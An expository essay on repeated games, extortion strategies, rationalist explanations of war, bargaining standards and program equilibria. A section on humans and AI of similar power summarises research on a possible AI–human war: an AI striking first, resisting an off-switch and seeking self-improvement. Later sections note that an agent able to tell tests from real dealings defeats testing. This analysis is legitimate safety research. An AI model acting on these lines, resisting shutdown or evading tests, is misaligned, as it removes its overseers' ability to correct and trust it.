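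Agents may also misread each other. If each move has a 1 in 8 chance of appearing as its opposite, two agents who follow grim trigger will on average see their first apparent defection in about the fourth round, then punish each other for ever over an accident. Forgiving strategies avoid this, but too much forgiveness invites real defection. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) proved that the folk theorem can still hold when the players see only a noisy public signal of what they did. Roughly, the main condition is that the signals must distinguish one player's departure from the agreed strategy from another's, so that the players know whom to punish.

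### Tit-for-tat and extortion

Since theory allows so many equilibria, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two computer tournaments around 1980 to find out which strategies do well. The first had 14 entries from game theorists and a fixed number of rounds. The second had 62 entries, and its games ended at random so that no entrant could plan for a known last round. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, won both. It never outscores its opponent in a match, but it won overall because it sustained long runs of mutual cooperation with many opponents, so its success depended on who else had entered. In later simulations, two other largely cooperative strategies did better. One was a more forgiving version of tit-for-tat, and the other was "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after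 0 or 1.

These results encouraged the view that the repeated dilemma favours fair play. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can in fact impose an unfair split. In their "zero-determinant" strategies, a player's chance of cooperating depends only on what happened in the previous round. Call this player X and her opponent Y, and call whatever either gets above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 a surplus. To get three times Y's surplus, X can play as follows:

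| Last round (X, Y) | X's surplus | Y's surplus | X's surplus minus 3 × Y's | X's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Cooperate, defect | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X sets her probability of cooperating by starting from her last move (1 for cooperating, 0 for defecting) and adding 1/26 of the number in the fourth column. Over a long game, these adjustments must average out to zero, because her rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. The fourth column must therefore average zero too, so X's average surplus is three times Y's whatever Y does.

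If Y always defects, both players average 1 point a round. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, and X averages about 3.73 points a round while Y averages about 1.91. Y can't do better against X's fixed strategy, so an opponent that adjusts its play only to raise its own score will drift towards full cooperation and raise X's score too. A longer memory would not help Y. The folk theorem had already shown that unequal outcomes can be stable, but here one player can enforce the inequality alone.

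The amount X can extort is limited. If she demands a larger multiple, her best possible average rises towards 4.33 but Y's falls towards 1, which leaves Y almost no reason to cooperate. And if Y realises that X could change her strategy, he may refuse to cooperate until she offers better terms, though this lowers both their scores. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusing won't get Y better terms if X has committed to her strategy and stopped paying attention.

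### Whether extortion lasts

Biologists soon asked whether extortion would spread in a population where successful strategies multiply. It generally does not, because extortioners meet each other more often as they spread, and two extortioners hold each other to an average of 1. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, describe a related strategy that fixes any opponent's average at 2. It beats win-stay, lose-shift by about 2.45 to 2, but it gets only 2 against its own kind, while win-stay, lose-shift gets 3 against its own. In a population divided equally between the two, it therefore averages 2.23, compared with 2.5 for win-stay, lose-shift. In their calculations, it died out even when it began with 90 per cent of the population. It could survive if its users recognised and cooperated with each other,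 though Adami and Hintze expect opponents to evolve ways around this.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that evolution favours the opposite kind of zero-determinant strategy. A "generous" player ensures that whenever the two fall short of full cooperation, it loses more than its opponent. Simulated populations that began with extortionate strategies moved to generous ones. When the researchers allowed every strategy with a one-round memory, the populations spent over 100 times longer near the most robust generous strategies than they would have by chance. Very small populations were an exception, because in them a strategy can succeed by outscoring its rival even when this lowers its own score.

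Extortion can last between two separate populations, such as hosts and parasites or rulers and subjects, because extortioners never meet each other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, simulated hosts and the symbionts living inside them. When both evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts evolved faster, they did well at first by adapting to their hosts, but in the long run the hosts came to extort them and took more than 90 per cent of the surplus on average. The slower side gained the advantage because the faster side adapted to it. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (2026) concludes that zero-determinant strategies, which include extortion, shifted the problem from how cooperation emerges to how to control other agents.

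The victim can exploit the same advantage by refusing to adapt. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) describes "unbending" strategies, including generous ones, against which an extortioner does best by offering a fair split. Suppose Y commits to a generous strategy that always leaves him twice as far below 3 as X. If X demands three times his surplus, the two rules together give her an average of 2.2 and him 1.4. If she demands five times his surplus, her average falls to 2.11. If she plays fairly, both get 3. Extortion therefore helps X against an opponent who adjusts to it but hurts her against one who doesn't, though Y loses more than X for as long as the standoff lasts.

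Experiments with people show both patterns. In studies that Chen and Fu review, people punished extortionate computer programs by cooperating less, even though this cost them money. But in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, where the games were long and people knew their opponent was a computer, the extortionate program earned more than the generous one. More than half of the extortionate players eventually earned more on average than they would have from mutual cooperation. People may be less likely to resist an unfair split when they don't think anyone is treating them unfairly or that resisting will change the other side's behaviour.

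### How people play repeated games

Fudenberg and Maskin later complained that the theory of repeated games "does not make sharp predictions". Experiments can help by showing which of the many equilibria people reach, if any. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, covering 157,170 choices by 2,415 people under 32 combinations of payoffs and discount factors. Experiments can't run forever, so most of the games ended at random. After each round there was a fixed chance of another, and this chance served as the discount factor. Participants played many such games, usually with a new partner each time.

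From these data the survey estimates how often people would cooperate in the first round of a mild dilemma, equivalent to payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0:

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

The prospect of future rounds greatly increases cooperation among experienced players but has little effect on beginners, which explains why the first experiments, in which people played only one repeated game, found weak effects. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* found more cooperation in games that ended at random than in games with a known length and the same expected number of rounds. When players know which round is the last, cooperation collapses as that round approaches, though it rarely collapses from the first round, as theory predicts it should.

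People cooperate more often when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but this is only a rough guide to what they do. In the seventh game, 14 per cent of first moves were cooperative where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and 49 per cent where it could. The second figure averages very different results, and in some cases where cooperation could be an equilibrium, hardly anyone tried it.

Much of the explanation is that players don't know what their partners will do. The threshold of 0.5 assumes that the partner follows grim trigger, but the partner might always defect instead. With the standard payoffs and a discount factor of 0.6, the choice between these two strategies looks like this:

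| | Grim trigger | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 7.5, 7.5 | 1.5, 6.5 |
| **Always defect** | 6.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the better choice only for a player who thinks the partner is likely enough to cooperate too. At a discount factor of 0.5, the player would have to be certain that the partner will follow grim trigger. At 0.6 a 50 per cent chance is enough, at 0.75 a 20 per cent chance, and at 0.9 about 6 per cent. The required confidence also depends on the sucker's payoff, which does not affect the minimum discount factor at which cooperation can be an equilibrium. In one experiment with a discount factor of 0.75, the sucker's payoff was equivalent to −15 instead of 0. Cooperation could still be an equilibrium, but a player needed to be 80 per cent sure of the partner, and very few people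 cooperated.

Dal Bó and Fréchette find that this required level of confidence predicts behaviour better than the equilibrium threshold does. In the seventh game, people opened by cooperating 56 per cent of the time where they needed 50 per cent confidence or less, and 16 per cent of the time otherwise. Cooperation became common only where players needed very little confidence. People were also 12 percentage points more likely to open by cooperating if their previous partner had done so. A few early encounters could therefore lead two groups with the same payoffs and the same patience to different habits.

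Most people's play fitted one of three simple strategies: always defect, grim trigger or tit-for-tat. Turn-taking was rare. When one experiment changed the payoffs so that only turn-taking could be stable, cooperation fell quickly and there were few signs of turn-taking. Players were more patient with apparent defections when they saw their partners' moves imperfectly. About half of play, on average, then fitted strategies more complex than grim trigger or tit-for-tat. These strategies wait for a second or third bad signal before punishing, or return to cooperation afterwards. They accounted for only 15 per cent of play when players saw their partners' moves perfectly.

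Goodwill explains little of this cooperation. In one study in the survey, people also played a dictator game, in which they could give some of their money to a stranger who had no say. Those who gave more also cooperated more in repeated dilemmas where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, but where it could be, generous and selfish people cooperated about equally often. Most said they were trying to earn the most points in the long run.

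## Why agents fight when both would gain from a settlement

The threat of future punishment works only while both parties remain in the game. A war can remove one of them for good, so repeated dealings alone can't rule out war. But war is wasteful, so both sides would usually gain by settling. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why they often fail to do so, and argued that the usual explanations leave this question open. The lack of a world government to stop states from attacking each other doesn't explain why they fail to settle. Nor does a state's expectation that it will gain more from a war than it will lose, because the other side might have conceded as much without a war.

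### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. In a war, A wins with probability p and B wins otherwise, but the fighting destroys a share d of the prize. War is therefore worth p(1 − d) to A on average, and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. These values are their disagreement point. A will accept any share of at least p(1 − d), and B will let A have any share up to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The gap between these limits, called the bargaining range, is always d, the share that war would destroy.

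If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, both sides prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 to a war. If p is 0.9, the range runs from 0.72 to 0.92, so a peaceful settlement can be very unequal. A deal also exists when one side would rather fight than keep what it has. Suppose A now holds 0.3. A would gain by going to war, which is worth 0.4 to each side. But B would rather give A another 0.1 and keep 0.6 than fight.

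In his proof, Fearon assumes that the prize is divisible, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that both know there is some true probability of victory. He does not assume any goodwill, so opposed interests alone do not explain war, even though each side's gain in dividing the prize is the other's loss.

### When the sides disagree about the odds

The two sides may have different estimates of A's chance of winning. Let a be A's estimate and b be B's. A then demands at least a(1 − d), while B will concede at most 1 − (1 − b)(1 − d). No deal satisfies both if the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to

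a − b > d/(1 − d).

If war destroys a fifth of the prize (d = 0.2), the two sides fight when their estimates of A's chance of winning differ by more than the threshold of 0.25. Suppose A puts its chance at 0.7 and B puts A's chance at 0.4. A demands at least 0.56 of the prize and B will concede no more than 0.52, so they fight. If A's estimate were 0.6, it would settle for 0.48 and they could agree. The threshold rises steeply as war becomes more destructive. If war destroys 5 per cent of the prize, a disagreement of little more than 5 percentage points prevents a deal, but if it destroys half, no disagreement is large enough to prevent one.

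Two rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same estimate of how a war would go, so a lasting disagreement requires private information, such as what one side knows about the quality of its own troops. But both could gain by sharing this information, because they could then find a settlement that both prefer to war. Fearon therefore argues that private information leads to war only when a side also has a reason to hide or misrepresent it.

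One such reason is that a side gets a better deal if it looks stronger or more willing to fight than it is. Fearon shows that talk is useless in a simple model where A makes a demand and B either accepts it or goes to war. If some announcement by B led A to demand less, B would make that announcement whether or not it was willing to fight, so A would learn nothing from it. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and such warnings had little effect in Berlin. To be believed, a side must do something a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising its army, and this may make war more likely.

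A side may also have reason to hide its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought their army would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved. Most historians of the war think Japan would have compromised if Russia had. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its army, and Japan could not reveal its plan for winning without making the plan less likely to work.

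### When disclosure or mediation can help

Better negotiating procedures can prevent some of these wars. *Causes of War*, a survey by Baliga and Sjöström (2024), distinguishes uncertainty about a side's costs from uncertainty about its strength. Suppose both sides know that they are evenly matched and that war would cost A 0.1 of the prize. B's cost is 0.3 with a probability of 80 per cent and 0.1 otherwise, and only B knows which. If A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it could offer B 0.4, which B would always accept, and keep 0.6. But A would get 0.72 on average by offering 0.2, even though B would reject this if its cost were low, which creates a 20 per cent risk of war. A mediator who proposed equal shares could remove this risk, because both sides prefer half the prize to war whatever their costs, although A would still rather make its own offer.

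If a side's strength is known only to itself and war does little enough damage, no mediator can guarantee peace. Suppose A and B are disputing a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. B is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.8 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.2 chance. A strong B will not settle for less than 0.7. If B could get 0.7 just by claiming to be strong, a weak B would claim it too, and A would be left with 0.3 either way. A can expect 0.4 from war, so it would refuse. Baliga and Sjöström's formula gives a chance of war of at least 25 per cent here under any procedure. In the most peaceful arrangement, B gets 0.4 in peace if it admits to being weak. If it claims to be strong, it faces an even chance of war and otherwise gets 0.7. A weak B can expect only 0.4 from bluffing, so it has no reason to bluff.

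Disclosure would solve this problem if inspectors could verify B's strength. A would then offer a strong B at least 0.7 and could offer a weak B as little as 0.1, and in each case both sides would prefer the deal to war. Refusing inspection would not help a weak B much, because A would reason that a strong B would have let the inspectors in. But disclosure works only if the other side can check the information and can't exploit it. A rebel group that reveals who funds it, for example, makes it easier for the government to cut off the money.

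Private information also explains some wars better than others. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, observes that civil wars often continue for years after each side has learned what the other can do. Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of Hitler's aims and deciding it would rather fight than satisfy them. *War Is in the Error Term* makes a different criticism of Fearon's account, arguing that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

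### The same obstacle in trade

Private information can also prevent a sale that would benefit both buyer and seller. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered a seller who owns a single object and a buyer who may value it more. Each knows only their own valuation. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, in general, no procedure can ensure a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, if both parties are free to walk away, neither can gain by lying, and no outsider subsidises the deal.

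Suppose each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A fixed price of 0.5 gives neither party a reason to lie, but a seller who values the object at 0.6 will not sell it at that price to a buyer who values it at 0.9. If the price depends on what the parties report, the seller has a reason to overstate his valuation and the buyer to understate hers. Even the best procedure loses about 16 per cent of the potential gains from trade.

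The theorem assumes that no single price would be acceptable to every possible buyer and seller. Baliga and Sjöström point out a parallel with war. When only costs are private, dividing the prize in proportion to strength is acceptable to everyone, but when strength is private, there may be no division that everyone would accept. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2015) drops the usual assumption that each extra dollar is worth the same to a party. Efficient trade is then generally possible, provided that private information doesn't affect the parties' utilities too strongly. Figueroa (2026) finds in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* that dividing identical assets between the parties at the start can make efficient trade easier. If the assets differ and each party owns one, the obstacle remains unless the assets are worth more together than apart.

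### When power is shifting

Two sides with no secrets from each other may still fight if neither can rely on a settlement to last. Suppose a prize is worth 1 in each of two periods. A is strong now, but B is growing stronger. A war now would decide who gets the prize in both periods, but would destroy a fifth of its value in each. A would win with probability 0.8, so fighting now is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28 to A.

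If A keeps the peace, the most B can give it in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period B sets the terms, and it will offer A only what A could expect from a war at that point:

| B's chance of winning later | A's war value later | Most A can get from peace | A's value of fighting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 1.28 |
| 0.65 | 0.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 1.08 | 1.28 |

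A keeps the peace if B's later chance of winning a war will be 0.5, but fights if it will be 0.9. In the second case, both would gain from a binding agreement. If A received 0.7 in each period and B received 0.3, A would have a total of 1.40 instead of the 1.28 it expects from fighting, and B would have 0.60 instead of 0.32. But once B had grown stronger, it could expect 0.72 from a war and would no longer settle for 0.3. A can foresee this, so it fights now. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it.

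A can reach this conclusion without fearing an attack or doubting B's motives. Fearon emphasises that the declining side fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. German leaders in 1914 worried that Russian military power was growing. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger.

The result also depends on who makes the later offers. In Powell's version of the model, the declining side makes them, so it keeps whatever the two sides save by avoiding a second-period war. A would then get 0.28 in the second period even if B's chance of winning were 0.9. Peace would be worth 1.28 to A, the same as war.

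Patience makes this problem worse, although it made cooperation easier in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the prize lasts forever, giving A all of it for one period does little to make up for a permanent loss of power. Powell finds that sufficiently patient sides fight if the shift in the probability of victory exceeds d/(1 − d), which is again 0.25 when d is 0.2. If B's chance of victory will rise from 0.2 to 0.5, A keeps the peace in the two-period example but fights at any discount factor above 0.9 when the prize lasts forever.

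The advantage of striking first can have the same effect. If whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.65, each side needs at least 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the prize to refrain from attacking, and those two shares add up to more than the whole prize. Both would prefer an equal split to a war in which neither had the advantage of surprise, but neither can trust the other to wait. Fearon doubts that this alone has caused many wars. Leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of attacking, but Europe had already lived in peace with the same weapons.

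Sometimes what the two sides are bargaining over is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to demand more, and the Winter War followed. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave, only to see them return. They also describe how a series of small concessions can keep the peace if power grows smoothly with resources and the stronger party can at least promise not to attack before the next payment. This may fail if a single concession causes a sudden jump in power. A rising side can also reassure its rival by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon sees this in the old European practice of letting a state's rivals make compensating gains when it won territory.

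### Prizes that cannot be divided

If the prize is a throne or a holy site, the two sides may not be able to divide it. Giving it all to one side leaves the other with nothing, and since war between equals is worth 0.4 to each, the side left out would do better by fighting. Fearon accepts that this could cause a war but thinks it seldom does, because the sides can usually pay each other, bring in other issues, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

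Powell argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. If the sides toss a coin for the prize, each can expect 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 it can expect from war. But the side that loses the toss gets nothing, and it could still expect 0.4 from fighting. The toss therefore prevents war only if something binds the loser to accept the result. Baliga and Sjöström add that pride or ideology may stop the sides from agreeing to a coin toss at all.

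### Humans and AI of similar power

Fearon's result is grounds for some optimism about AI. A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* points out that economic models do not generally predict war just because the parties have different utility functions, and concludes that AI systems would probably compromise with humans. But this argument assumes that the parties are rational, have adequate information and can negotiate successfully. In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Goldstein (2025) considers AI systems that reason strategically, have goals that conflict with human goals and are roughly as powerful as humanity. He argues that information failures and commitment problems are especially likely between such systems and humans.

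Goldstein first argues that the outcome of such a war would be hard to predict. A score on a capability test cannot be converted into a probability of victory, and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. The fighting might be mainly over data and networks, and biological weapons might be useless against AI. Trained systems are also opaque and may behave unexpectedly in new conditions.

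These difficulties don't guarantee disagreement, because both sides could be equally unsure. Goldstein therefore adds that AI systems may analyse evidence differently from humans, that bluffing may work better when capabilities are so uncertain, and that many people may assume AI will always be docile. If humans were certain of victory and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a deal acceptable to both sides would exist only if the AI put its own chance of winning at 25 per cent or less. Such overconfidence is an error of reasoning, not the private information of Fearon's rational model, but it may be just as important. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis took an opponent's firmness as evidence that their own side was less likely to win.

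The argument from shifting power is closer to the formal model. AI capabilities tend to improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and AI systems may increasingly help to build better ones. Humanity would then be the declining side with a reason to attack early, and an AI that anticipated this would have a reason to strike first. The two sides would also bargain over sources of power. Humans would want an off-switch, which would weaken the AI, and the AI would want permission to improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, since even limited self-improvement would shift the balance of power. But Baliga and Sjöström's result about small concessions suggests that limited steps could be safe if each side can keep short-term promises and power shifts gradually, though sudden jumps in capability would remain dangerous.

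Goldstein also expects such a war to escalate, because the two sides would lack focal points. These are obvious limits, such as sparing civilians, that help human enemies restrain a war.

To reduce disagreement about the odds, Goldstein recommends better tests of militarily relevant capabilities, more research into how AI systems work internally, war games, and designing AI to reason more like humans. These would mainly help humans judge the AI, which would still need a reliable way to judge human strength and resolve. To limit shifts in power, Goldstein suggests slowing the growth of capabilities and restricting the use of AI to improve AI. But if such limits steadily increased human control, the AI would be the declining side and have its own reason to fight early.

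Other proposals would make peace more valuable. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a place in democratic institutions, since democracies rarely fight each other, and using property and contract rights to encourage trade with them. If the end of trade raised the losses from war from 20 to 30 per cent of the prize, the largest disagreement about the odds that still allowed a deal would rise from 0.25 to about 0.43.

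Goldstein's argument depends heavily on how much such a war would destroy, which Goldstein does not estimate. If it would destroy half of what each side wants, neither disagreement about the odds nor a shift in power could rule out a deal in the simple model. But an AI might not care about much of the damage. In an even match where only humans bear the 20 per cent loss, the AI's possible share runs from 0.5 to 0.6, so the bargaining range is half as wide as before. The model also treats humanity and AI as two unified sides. Goldstein replies that AI systems could form their own government or fight a civil war without one, but people and AI systems might also ally against other people and AI systems.

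Goldstein limits the argument to AI of roughly human power. A much weaker AI would pose little danger, and a much stronger one would have no more need to bargain with humans than humans have to bargain with ants. Suppose an AI would win with probability 0.99 and war would destroy only 1 per cent of the prize. A bargaining range still exists, but humans would get only between 1 and 2 per cent of the prize. The AI could gain at most another 1 per cent by settling instead of fighting, and the burden of negotiating and policing an agreement might outweigh that gain.

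## Cooperative agents with different standards

Two agents with equal power, no secrets and the ability to make binding promises can still fail to agree if each wants a fair deal but they have different ideas of what is fair. Suppose A and B can share a pie if they agree how to divide it, and otherwise get nothing. If A's share is x, its utility is x. B gets the rest, and its utility is 4(1 − x), so a slice is worth four times as much to B as to A. Three well-known standards divide this pie very differently:

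| Standard | A's share | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal gains** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Largest product of gains (Nash solution)** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| **Largest sum of gains** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If A gains x from a share x of the pie and B gains 4(1 − x) from the rest, their gains are equal when x = 0.8. The product of their gains is largest when x = 0.5. The sum is 4 − 3x, which falls as A's share grows, so maximizing it gives B the whole pie.

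If A insists on equal gains and B on the Nash solution, A claims 0.8 of the pie and B claims 0.5. These claims add up to more than the whole pie, so if neither gives way, both get nothing, which is the worst outcome by all three standards. If they swapped standards, A would claim 0.5 and B 0.2. Both could then have what they claimed, but 0.3 of the pie would go to waste because each thought the other deserved it.

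### The axioms behind the standards

Each standard rests on axioms that sound reasonable. All three are efficient, meaning that no other division would make one agent better off without harming the other, and impartial, meaning that it makes no difference which agent is called A. So is a fourth, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975. It gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, which in this case is also half the pie. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, compare the four on three further axioms:

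| | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal gains | Largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Changing an agent's unit of utility changes nothing** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Removing options that nobody would have chosen changes nothing** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Better options never leave an agent worse off** | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The equal-gains and largest-sum rules fail the first axiom because they compare one agent's utility with the other's. If we measured B's utility as 1 − x, the equal-gains rule would give A 0.5 instead of 0.8.

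The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails the second condition, because removing options that weren't chosen can change its result. Suppose A can eat no more than half the pie. The Nash solution still gives A half, but Kalai–Smorodinsky now gives A only a third, because the most A could get has fallen from the whole pie to half.

Choosing the division with the largest total utility fails the third condition. If B's utility were only 0.5(1 − x), this standard would give A the whole pie. If B then came to enjoy pie eight times as much, every division would be at least as good for both agents as before, but the standard would give the whole pie to B and leave A with nothing.

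John Nash proved in 1950 that only his solution satisfies efficiency, impartiality and the first two of these axioms. His solution fails the third, so no standard satisfies all five, and an agent can always find a principled objection to the other's proposal.

### Learning agents with different standards

Stastny and colleagues tested whether such disagreements prevent AI agents from cooperating. They had in mind companies that train their systems separately and then have them negotiate with each other. In the simpler of their two bargaining games, two agents repeatedly choose between concerts:

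| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the largest total gain, and Stravinsky gives equal gains. Tossing a coin between them gives the largest product of expected gains, 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert.

In the other game, a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. They can pick up some coins only together and others only alone. Their total payoff is largest if they take only the shared coins, but these benefit one agent more than the other. A standard that penalises inequality therefore lets the disadvantaged agent sometimes take a coin of its own. For comparison, the researchers also used the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a simpler coin game, which each have only one obvious way to cooperate.

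One of their two training methods taught each agent to maximise a welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes for both players together. One function was the sum of the payoffs, and the other subtracted a penalty for inequality. The agents also learned to punish partners that seemed to defect. The researchers then paired agents from separate training runs. In the two games with one obvious way to cooperate, these pairs usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they had the same welfare function, and much worse on average if they had different ones. These are the scores for the grid game, where 0 means that cooperation failed and 1 is the best possible result by one of the two standards:

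| First agent's standard | Second agent: sum | Second agent: less inequality | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The agents scored 0.12 with the two standards assigned one way and 0.92 with them swapped. The pie example suggests this is probably because a difference in standards does the most damage when each agent's standard favours that agent. Some of the damage also came from agents mistaking a partner's attempt to follow a different fair standard for defection and punishing it.

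Agents that accepted either standard started with one and chose again at random if their partner seemed to be following the other. They punished only behaviour that fit neither standard. When one agent in the lowest-scoring pair was made flexible in this way, the pair's score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was changed.

But a partner can exploit a flexible agent by insisting on its own standard. Suppose that A prefers equal gains and B prefers the Nash solution, and that each can either insist on its own standard or accept both. If both are flexible, they choose a standard at random:

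| | B insists | B accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| **A accepts both** | 0.5, 2 | 0.65, 1.4 |

Each agent should insist if the other is flexible and be flexible if the other insists. This is a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The agents can therefore clash over who should be flexible, just as they clashed over the pie. Stastny and colleagues prove that, in general, if two agents follow different standards and neither is exploitable, each gets at most what it would have got under the standard it likes less. For the pie, A gets at most 0.5 and B at most 0.2, so at least 0.3 goes to waste.

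The experiments made agreement easier than it might be in practice, because the agents knew each other's payoffs and chose from a short list of standards.

### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people often coordinate without talking by choosing an option that stands out, which he called a focal point. If two people win a prize only by naming the same number from 1 to 100, they often choose 1, 50 or 100. An equal split is an obvious focal point when a pie is worth the same to both parties. It helps less when the pie is worth more to one of them, because equal shares and equal gains are then different splits, and both stand out.

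Different agents may also notice different things. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues gave more than 20 language models 28 questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When asked to choose the same answer as an unseen partner, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions. They did clearly worse on the Nottingham questions, where people often relied on cultural associations and the models tended to choose options in the middle. More reasoning did not help. One model often wrote long justifications and then chose the first option on a randomly ordered list. But when asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models matched or outperformed people.

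These results suggest that models trained on human writing share many, but not all, human focal points. They only partly answer Goldstein's worry that humans and AI would lack focal points for limiting a war. Sparing civilians works between human enemies because both sides have civilians and either can respond in kind if the other breaks the limit. AI systems might have no civilians or territory, and even tit-for-tat requires a way to respond in kind. An AI could therefore recognise every human focal point and still have nothing comparable at stake. Goldstein suggests creating the missing symmetry, for example by giving AI systems their own territory or publishing a list that matches each human city to a computing cluster.

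### Agents that read each other's rules

Software agents can show each other their code, which lets them make promises that depend on the other's decision rule. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. A simple example for the prisoner's dilemma is CliqueBot:

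```
read the opponent's code
if it is identical to this program's code: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 3 each. If one player submits any other program, the CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even if the players meet only once.

CliqueBot is useless between agents with different rules, since it defects if the opponent's code has even an extra space. *Math for AI safety* also describes FairBot, which cooperates only if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots will cooperate if they search long enough, even though each needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Roughly, it says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both FairBots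 cooperate. If there were a proof of it, both would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By the theorem, such a proof therefore exists.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a method that doesn't need proofs. A program cooperates unconditionally with some small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent's response to it and copies that response. When two such programs play each other, the simulations eventually end because one of the simulated programs cooperates unconditionally, and the programs simulating it copy that response in turn.

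But two conditional cooperators with different rules can fail to cooperate with each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) pairs a version of FairBot with a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. The paper proves that FairBot defects and the other program cooperates, for payoffs of 5 and 0 respectively. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program produces the other, so the two must choose opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. The programs differ only in what they do when they find no proof, but this is enough to prevent mutual cooperation.

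Duclaux and colleagues also show that partial transparency may not help at all. If each agent can change its behaviour without changing what the other sees, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the original game, which for the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Testing an agent is therefore not enough if the agent can tell tests from real dealings.

Even full transparency doesn't settle which standard to use. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that program games have a folk theorem, so programs can support any feasible payoffs that give each player at least its minmax value. One pair of programs could give A 0.8 of the pie and another 0.5, and the players would still have to agree on which pair to submit.

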